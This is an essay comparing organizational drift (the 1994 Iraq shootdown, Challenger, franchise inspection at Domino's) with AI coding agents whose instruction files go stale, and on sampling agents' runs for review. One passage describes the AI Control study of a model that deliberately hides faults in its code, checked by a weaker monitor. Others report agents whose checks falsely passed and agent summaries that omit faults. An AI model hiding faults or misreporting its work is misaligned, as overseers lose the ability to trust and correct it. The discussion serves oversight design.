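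One controller in the radar plane handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over to a colleague when they entered it. In practice he kept control of the helicopters. They usually flew only a few miles past the border, so two handovers per trip probably seemed a waste of effort. On April 14 they went much farther, and the controller responsible for the zone did not know they were there.

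### Snook's cycle

*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014), an undergraduate thesis, explains Snook's theory as a cycle of four stages. Designers write procedures for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others, so they include many cross-checks. People then follow these procedures on ordinary days, when the units hardly need one another and many of the steps seem pointless. Each unit begins to adapt the procedure to its own work, and every uneventful day makes the adaptation more of a habit. Finally, something makes the units depend on one another again, and each assumes that the others still follow the original procedure, although it has stopped doing so itself.

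Over Iraq, helicopters near the border and fighters high above them could go months without affecting each other, so their separate habits did little harm until both were in the same valley. The F-15 pilots also believed that no friendly aircraft entered the zone before fighters had searched it. The helicopters had an official exception to that rule, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots.

Some of what went wrong was a failure of control and coordination rather than drift. The pilots were under orders to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer on the radar plane who could stop an attack, but they did not. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored this officer when he told them to break off another interception, and the director of operations had then reminded their squadron to follow the orders. Officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots had a discipline problem and an intense rivalry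 with the F-16 pilots. GAO concedes, however, that a report to the officer might not have changed the outcome.

Other departures from procedure may not have mattered. The helicopters habitually used the wrong identification code in the zone, and the Air Force's accident board blamed this for one of the missing friendly responses. But GAO found that the fighters should have received that response whichever code the helicopters used.

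Snook's theory of practical drift fits the case well, but he derived it from that case. Bisbey notes that researchers have studied such drift only after accidents, so nobody knows how often it is harmless or even improves the work.

### Two other explanations

Leveson and colleagues pay more attention to the people in charge. In September 1991, most of the operation's ground forces left, along with the officer who coordinated helicopter flights with the Air Force. Nobody took over his job or updated the plan, which was still in force in 1994. Leveson and colleagues call this "asynchronous evolution", in which one part of an organization changes and the parts that depend on it do not. They also found that nobody had ever written a procedure for handing over helicopters, so the controllers were partly making up for its absence.

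They also dispute Snook's explanation of the missed handover. He attributed it to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. But controllers also skipped the handover on normal days, when they sat side by side.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had been finding damage to such seals after flights since 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the engineers analyzed it each time, judged the risk acceptable and reported it through NASA's official reviews. Damage that had once surprised them came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance and concluded that the managers involved had largely followed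 NASA's rules.

| Explanation | What changed | What an inspector comparing practice with the rules would have found |
|---|---|---|
| Snook | Daily practice moved away from the rules | Many departures, such as the wrong radio frequency |
| Leveson and colleagues | Parts of the organization changed at different times, and commanders did not check the effects | Some departures, but also an outdated plan and missing procedures |
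| Vaughan | Engineers came to accept more damage as normal | Very little, because they had followed the review process |

Regular inspections would therefore help most with the kind of drift Snook describes. At NASA, an inspector would have had to question the engineers' judgment about the seals.

### Instruction files that go stale

With AI agents, "drift" could mean at least three things. The project may change while its instruction file stays the same, an agent may stop following the file during a long session, or people may add to the file until its rules contradict one another.

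Estimates of how often developers revise these files vary widely. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company projects in which 73.8 percent of AI configuration files never changed once added. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a census of popular public projects in which developers had edited four in five sets of instructions. The two studies covered different kinds of projects, and a set of instructions has more chances to change than a single file because it may include several files.

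Instruction files can also stay inaccurate after people revise them. Christoph Treude and Sebastian Baltes ran an automatic checker on 356 public projects and found that 23.0 percent had instruction files with apparently outdated references to code. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three outdated instructions from active projects. After those instructions became wrong, people edited the files 2, 13 and 4 times without correcting the instructions.

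Mehtiyev and colleagues had two models fix bugs in these projects in 732 runs, with the outdated line left in place, corrected or deleted. One line gave a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents ran this command in 78 of the 80 runs with the outdated line. It found no tests, but the way the agents shortened its output made the computer report success. As a result, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair tested nothing in 19 of its 40 runs. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run than with the correct command, an increase of a third. Deleting the line saved no calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

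The outdated lines in the instruction file mattered only when the task led agents to them. Agents followed an outdated procedure in about two-thirds of runs, but never went to an outdated location their tasks did not require. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a measure of task success would not have shown the wasted work. No agent corrected the file, so the next one would run into the same problem.

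An outdated rule about how to write code can do more damage. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents always chose the better of two methods when a written standard agreed with the existing code, and chose it a third of the time when there was no standard. They never chose it when the standard prescribed the worse method.

### Long sessions

An agent can also start with an accurate file and gradually stop following it. In McMillan's trial, Claude became less likely to add the required comment as a session went on. But in sessions where Claude left the comment out, it still added one to 55 percent of the functions that followed. This looks more like intermittent forgetting than Snook's third stage, in which people settle into a new routine.

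Whether an agent keeps following a rule seems to depend partly on the kind of rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested three requirements and five prohibitions in long technical conversations. By the thirteenth turn, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every reply, but 63 percent of its replies contained bullet points, which the instructions forbade. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, never broke that prohibition. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would think Mistral was still following its instructions, and might not notice if it also began to ignore a more serious prohibition.

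*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an agent that helped people reflect, also found that the agent departed further from its instructions as sessions went on. But some of its failures had little to do with session length. For example, it praised people in about half its turns despite a strongly worded instruction not to. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 57 long coding sessions and found that even leading models can lose their usual manner as assistants, but it did not measure whether they still obeyed rules.

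*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) offers an explanation for this drift, based on the design of one such agent. The instructions stay at the beginning of the context window, while the model attends more and more to recent messages. The harness can therefore insert a short reminder when a rule becomes relevant. Just after the agent edits code, for example, the harness can remind it to run the tests. If there were too many reminders, the agent would soon overlook them as easily as the original instructions.

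### Files that only grow

Developers tend to add instructions and seldom delete them, so a file can collect conflicting rules. A file with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, as with the pairs of people in the pottery studio. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, and 100 rules make 4,950. If one pair in 1,000 conflicts, the shorter file contains about one conflict and the longer one about five. Researchers have better figures on how fast the files grow than on how many contradictions they contain.

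Human organizations add rules in the same way. Bisbey warns that they tend to respond to an accident with more procedures, which can start Snook's cycle again. After the shootdown, three military reviews produced about 350 recommendations between them. Some changes were clearly useful, such as listing helicopter flight times in the daily orders and giving helicopters radios that could reach the fighters. But crews may later find any added procedure pointless on an ordinary day.

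### Habit and memory

Practical drift depends on experience: people learn over many uneventful days that they can skip a step, and they teach newcomers to do the same. Crews on the radar plane changed about once a month, so experienced staff flew with each new crew on its first mission to show it how things were really done. An agent without memory of earlier sessions is like a new crew without these guides. It starts each session from the written text, so habits from the previous session may disappear.

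The same agent is more likely than staff to follow an outdated rule. Suppose the refund office's warehouse replaces the red bin for damaged goods with a cage. The clerks tell one another, but nobody updates the written procedure. The agent follows the written procedure, so it keeps sending damaged goods to the red bin, which nobody empties anymore.

But agents don't obey every outdated instruction. In Xu and Wu's experiment they usually followed the file, but when the rule was about how to store amounts of money, Claude Code followed it less than half the time. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* found that agents in real projects consistently followed some instructions and almost never followed others.

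Memory that lasts between sessions lets agents learn from experience, much as staff do. Claude Code can save notes automatically, but Xu and Wu switched this feature off, so their results apply to an agent with no experience of the project. With memory, an agent might record that the tests have moved and avoid the outdated command next time. It might also record that skipping a slow test caused no trouble, and keep skipping it in later sessions.

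Agents can also pick up a habit from the code. If agents leave out a required comment often enough, later agents will see mostly code without it. If those agents are also given Xu and Wu's extra sentence, which instructs them to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the file, the omission could become the new convention unless somebody acts on the conflicts they report.

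## Franchise manuals and field inspection

An organization can catch drift from its written procedures by regularly checking daily work against them. Franchise chains do this in thousands of stores that they don't run. In a franchise, a company (the franchisor) sells a franchisee the right to run a business under its name and by its methods. Klein (1995) explains in *Economics of Franchise Contracts* that the chain gets the benefits of scale, such as in building a brand, while the profits give the local owner a reason to work hard. But the owner can also profit by cutting corners, because customers who get a bad meal blame the whole chain. Franchisors therefore write detailed standards and send inspectors, and a company could govern its AI agents in a similar way.

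### The manual and the visits

A franchise contract requires the franchisee to follow an operations manual. *Decision Structures in Franchise Systems of the Plural Form* (Kranz and Lewin-Solomons, 2008) notes that most chains can change this manual without asking their franchisees. *Redrawing and Redefining* (Dimitri, Garner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the limits of that power. In 1966, a Florida court let Burger King require more meat in its hamburgers under a contract that only obliged the franchisee to follow the company's specifications. The court reasoned that restaurants could stay uniform only if the standards could change for all of them.

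Courts have also stopped some changes. The hotel chain Super 8 could redesign its loyalty program but could not raise the fee from 2 to 7 percent, because the contract capped it. A chain that enforces a rule selectively may also have trouble enforcing it at all. When a chocolate shop did not install its chain's new sales system, an appeals court declined to call this a material breach, partly because the chain had let other shops keep their old systems.

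The owner usually trains with the franchisor before opening, and a field consultant visits from time to time afterward. *Franchise Field Consultant Development*, by the consultancy MSA Worldwide, describes the consultant as a coach who is "not a manager or supervisor". Chains also send inspectors, who grade the store against a checklist, and mystery shoppers, who pose as customers. If the store falls short, the franchisor can send a notice of default. The owner then normally has a cure period, often 30 days, to fix the problem before the franchisor may end the contract. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) describes a McDonald's licensee who saved money by holding food so long that the company's inspectors found it difficult to eat. McDonald's terminated his license, and a court upheld the termination.

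### Inspection at Domino's

The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014) describes one such system in unusual detail. The case concerns a store in Southern California that Daniel Poff bought in 2008 and ran for about a year. Domino's had about 9,000 stores worldwide at the time and owned only 500 of them.

The manual covered ingredients, food preparation, deliveries, store hours, cash handling, signs, uniforms and grooming, and it set minimum age and experience requirements for drivers. Poff had to take Domino's training himself. His new employees learned to make pizza from programs on a computer system that Domino's required him to buy, and Domino's could use the same system to track some of his sales.

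Claudia Lee, the area leader, monitored 101 franchises. She testified that she visited Poff's store every two weeks, though he remembered seeing her less often. Visiting all 101 that often would have meant ten stores every working day, so she probably visited most of them less often. She also ordered food by phone to check its quality. Other inspectors came four times during the year, and Poff knew of two mystery calls. The inspectors rated customer orders, food preparation, packaging, uniforms and cleanliness on their forms.

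Lee coached owners and staff on matters such as pizza-making and hygiene. If a store had an immediate hazard, such as poor refrigeration, Domino's sometimes asked the owner to close it temporarily. If an owner did not follow required procedures, Lee could recommend a notice of default. At Poff's store, she found a manager using Domino's bags to deliver other food outside the store's area. She and Poff wrote a plan to deal with it, and Poff later fired the manager.

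In 2009, Domino's wrote to Poff about unapproved products, deliveries outside his territory, missing financial records and unpaid fees. It placed him in default and then terminated his contract. Domino's would have discovered at least two of those problems, the missing records and the unpaid fees, without anyone visiting the store.

### Who supervises the staff

Taylor Patterson, who served customers at Poff's store, alleged that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her. She sued both the store and Domino's, arguing that Domino's had so much control over the business that it was her employer too. The court disagreed by four votes to three and ended her claim against Domino's before trial.

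The majority held that detailed standards, even vigorously enforced ones, do not by themselves make a franchisor responsible for how a franchisee's employees treat one another. The franchisor is responsible only if it has kept or taken on a general right of control over matters such as hiring, supervision and discipline. Poff had hired Patterson himself, written his own harassment policy and suspended the assistant manager.

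The dissenting judges mostly accepted this test but thought a jury should apply it. Lee had told Poff to "get rid of this guy", and Poff testified that owners who ignored their area leader were soon out of business. An inspector who can recommend ending the contract may not need to give orders, because the owner will treat her suggestions as orders.

Other courts have judged franchisors' liability differently. *Drafting Franchise Agreements After Patterson v. Domino's* (Grueneberg, Schneiderman and Chiu, 2016), written by lawyers whose firm represented Domino's, contrasts two tests. The older test is whether the franchisor controls how the franchisee works in general, and the newer one is whether it controls the particular activity that caused the harm. Under the older test, Delaware's supreme court allowed a claim against Hilton to go ahead in 1978, partly because Hilton's manual required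 detailed records and Hilton could enter the hotel to inspect it. Courts have also protected franchisees from too much supervision. Dimitri and colleagues describe how Hampton Inn planned to settle guests' complaints itself if a hotel had not done so within two days. A court rejected the plan because daily operations were the franchisee's job.

Domino's still required direct supervision but made Poff responsible for it. The contract required the store to be under Poff's "direct, on-premises supervision" at all times. When a company gives an AI agent a manual and later reads some of its work, nobody has Poff's duty to supervise the agent as it works, unless the user who assigned the task watches the agent or the company has another agent do so.

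### Where chains rely on owners

James Brickley and Frederick Dark argued in 1987 that a salaried manager needs more watching than an owner, so chains should franchise the stores that are costly to monitor. Lafontaine and Slade (2013), in *Incentive and Strategic Contracting*, report that in Brickley and Dark's data from selected franchising firms, stores farther from the monitoring headquarters were more often franchised. This suggests that inspections do not fully replace an owner's self-interest. Brickley and Dark also found that chains were more likely to own stores with little repeat business. The owner of a highway restaurant loses few future customers by serving a bad meal, so self-interest protects the brand less there.

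Lafontaine and Slade list nine studies of this kind, including one of Taco Bell restaurants in northern California and western Nevada, and conclude that chains franchise more when monitoring behavior costs more. *Control Modes in International Service Operations* finds the same for service firms operating abroad, where both cultural and geographical distance make monitoring harder.

Lafontaine and Slade explain the pattern with a model in which the chain has two clues to how hard a manager works, the store's sales and what inspectors see. If errors in the two clues are unrelated, the manager's best share of sales is

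share = 1 / (1 + r·s + s/m)

Here r is how much the manager dislikes risk, s is the variance that luck adds to sales, and m is the variance of the errors in inspectors' reports. If r and s are both 1, the manager should get 17 percent of sales when inspections are accurate (m = 0.25) and 44 percent when they are poor (m = 4). As inspection gets worse, the chain should make the manager more like an owner. Conversely, when sales are a poor measure of one person's effort, for instance because a team made them, firms are more likely to use their own employees.

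None of these studies experimentally varied how far stores were from headquarters, and distant stores may differ in other ways. For example, a chain may know less about a distant market and want an owner who knows it better.

Most established chains own some stores and franchise the rest. Kranz and Lewin-Solomons cite an average of 15 percent company-owned. In a 1997 article, Jeffrey Bradach examined five large American restaurant chains that did both. The chains supervised their own managers closely but had to persuade franchisees. Bradach argued that each kind of store helped the other, because franchisees contributed ideas, company stores let the chain test changes and show that they worked, and managers could compare the two. Five case studies cannot show how much a chain gains from the mixture.

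Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2009) used Los Angeles County inspections, rather than chains' own reports, to compare restaurants' hygiene. Chain restaurants were cleaner than independent ones, but franchised restaurants were less clean than company-owned ones. Jin and Leslie concluded that franchisees were partly free-riding on the chain's reputation. Hygiene improved after restaurants had to post their grades where customers could see them.

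Chabaud, Lavit d'Hautefort and Saussier studied 150 units of a French chain in *The Rational of Plural Forms*. They found that franchised units did better than company-owned ones on both finances and quality once each unit's characteristics were taken into account, although the unadjusted comparison favored company-owned units. Company-owned units responded more quickly when the chain imposed a change. A chain may therefore get good work from its franchisees but still have trouble getting them to adopt a new version of the manual.

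### When a store departs from the manual

Inspectors assume that a store should follow the manual, but its owner may know her customers better than the chain does. In *Reproducing Knowledge* (2012), Sidney Winter, Gabriel Szulanski and colleagues followed the units of one large franchise organization over time and found that those that departed from its template were more likely to fail. This supports precise copying, at least in that organization. However, a store that is already losing money may try something new out of desperation, in which case the trouble caused the departure. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* notes that earlier researchers blamed such departures either on poor attempts to adapt to local conditions or on routines that drifted without anyone thinking about it. An inspector should treat the two differently, since only an owner who was trying to adapt can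 explain what she intended.

Some departures from the manual are improvements. McDonald's franchisees invented the Filet-O-Fish, the Big Mac and the Egg McMuffin, which the company added to its menu across the country. These successes do not show how many local ideas failed, but they suggest that a chain should have a way to test an idea in a few stores before deciding whether to forbid it or require it everywhere.

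The chain also needs a reason to judge ideas by their profits. *The Plural Form in Franchising* argues that franchisees supply the initiative, but a chain evaluates innovations properly only if it owns enough stores of its own. Franchisees usually pay the chain a share of their sales, called a royalty, and bear the costs alone, so the chain can gain from an idea that loses money for them. Suppose a new dish would add $10,000 a year to each store's sales but cost $12,000 to provide, and the royalty is 5 percent. Each franchisee would lose $2,500, while the chain would gain $500 from each franchised store and lose $2,000 on each store it owns.

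| Stores the chain owns, out of 100 | Royalties gained | Lost in its own stores | Chain's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $0 | +$50,000 |
| 15 | $42,500 | $30,000 | +$12,500 |
| 25 | $37,500 | $50,000 | −$12,500 |

A chain that owned 15 of the stores would still require the dish, but one that owned 25 would not. In the model by Kranz and Lewin-Solomons, this gives chains a reason to own some stores even if franchisees run them more efficiently. The same problem can arise inside a company that uses AI agents. If one department writes the agents' instructions and another pays for their running time, the first department has little reason to leave out a slow and useless step.

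### What a sample can find

An inspector sees only a small part of a store's work. If a share p of all the work is defective, and she checks n items chosen at random, she finds at least one defect with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of items are defective, an inspector who checks 20 has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one defect. She would need to check 59 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

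| Defect rate | Chance that 20 items include a defect | Chance that 59 do | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

The chance of catching a fault depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the business. If 5 percent of a chain's pizzas are faulty, it needs to check about 59 to be fairly sure of finding a faulty one, whether it sells 10,000 or 10 million. Sampling can therefore find common faults in a large operation with few checks, but it is nearly useless for finding rare ones.

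The formula assumes that the inspector recognizes every defect she sees. The programmers in the trial by Dissanayake and colleagues caught only about four in ten of the faults that had passed the automatic checks. At that rate, if 5 percent of items were defective, an inspector would notice defects in only 2 percent of the items she checked. Her chance of finding at least one defect in a sample of 20 would fall to 33 percent, and she would need to check 149 items to raise it to 95 percent.

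The formula also assumes that she picks items at random. An inspector who comes on Tuesdays will never catch a store that undercooks its pizzas only on busy Saturday nights. If she knows what kinds of work there are, she can do better than random sampling by checking each kind. Suppose an agent in the refund office handles 20 equally common kinds of request and always gets one kind wrong. A random sample of 20 requests has a 36 percent chance of missing that kind, while a sample with one request of each kind is certain to include it.

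Inspecting a sample also leaves the defects outside it uncorrected. If the agent handles 200 requests a day and gets 5 percent wrong, a random sample of 20 contains one of the ten bad cases on average. The supervisor can correct that one, but the other nine customers still have the wrong answer. Sampling is useful mainly when what she learns from the one case prevents others like it.

### Deterring owners and correcting the manual

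A store inspection can prevent later faults by deterring the owner or by improving the manual. Suppose an owner could save $300 a month by using cheaper, unapproved cheese. An inspector has a 10 percent chance of catching him in any month, and one in ten owners caught this way eventually loses his franchise, which is worth $100,000. Using the cheese therefore costs him an expected $1,000 a month, so he has good reason to buy the approved kind, even on days when nobody inspects. This deterrent doesn't depend on whether the manual is any good.

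Suppose inspectors find lukewarm pizza in 30 of 100 stores. All 30 owners may be careless, but more likely the chain's heated bags don't work or its delivery areas are too large. The chain can discover this only if it compares findings across stores. If it treats each finding as the owner's failure, it will send 30 notices of default without fixing the bags or the delivery areas.

Deterrence can also make problems harder to correct. An owner who fears losing his franchise has a reason to hide problems from the inspector, including problems with the manual. Lee had to both coach Poff and decide whether to recommend a notice of default, which probably made Poff less willing to tell her what was going wrong.

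### Reading a sample of agents' runs

A company can set up much of this system for AI agents. An instruction file serves as the manual, the harness logs what each agent does, and a reviewer reads a sample of finished runs.

The deterrent effect of field inspection has no clear counterpart for AI agents. An agent has no share of the business and no contract to lose, so reviewing its runs does not by itself make it more careful. Some models respond to a description of enforcement in their prompt, as Gemini 3 Flash did, but a company can write that description without reviewing anything. The company can also threaten to switch to another developer's model, but that pressures the developer rather than the agent.

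Faults are easier to detect in an agent's run than in a restaurant. Lee could judge only what she saw during a visit, but a reviewer can choose a run after it has finished and read it from beginning to end. Because the reviewer chooses afterward, the agent cannot prepare that run specially for inspection. The reviewer should read the harness's record of the agent's actions, because the agent's own summary may leave out the fault.

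Instructions are also quicker to correct for AI agents than for franchises. A chain that changes its manual has to retrain owners, some of whom may go to court, while a change to a shared instruction file reaches every new session that loads it. Agents may still not follow the new rule.

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to evaluate AI products, recommend that teams start by reviewing about 100 recorded runs. A reviewer notes what first went wrong in each run, groups the notes into kinds of failure, and keeps reading until no new kinds appear. A sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including a failure that affects 3 percent of runs, but only a 63 percent chance of including one that affects 1 percent.

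Cemri and colleagues did something similar with their list of 14 ways that agent teams fail. Experts built the list by closely reading about 150 runs, and a model then used it to classify many more. Commercial tools support the same division of labor. LangSmith, a monitoring service from LangChain, lets a team choose what fraction of runs an automatic evaluator grades and queue selected runs for people to read.

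Reviewers can also concentrate on the runs most likely to be bad. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues studied how people who have time to check only a little code can use a strong model that might deliberately hide faults in the code it writes. In one method, a weaker but more trusted model rates how suspicious each program looks, and people check the most suspicious ones.

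This finds more faults per hour if the scores are any good, but it gives a biased estimate of the overall fault rate. If half of the suspicious runs are faulty, the company still doesn't know how many of the others are. The company also never reads a run whose fault the scoring model can't detect, like the refund for the recalled heater. A reviewer with time for 20 runs a day might therefore read the 10 most suspicious and 10 chosen at random.

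When the reviewer finds a fault, she may need to add a software check if the agent broke a clear rule, but if it followed a bad rule, she needs to improve the rule. She should then read new runs to see whether the change worked. If the fault used to appear in 5 percent of runs and she finds none in 59 new ones, the change has probably helped, since an unchanged agent would produce 59 runs without the fault only about one time in 20.

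When an agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, sampled review helps that customer only if the reviewer happens to pick that case. Where a single mistake would do serious harm, the company still needs a person to approve the action first, or software that blocks it.
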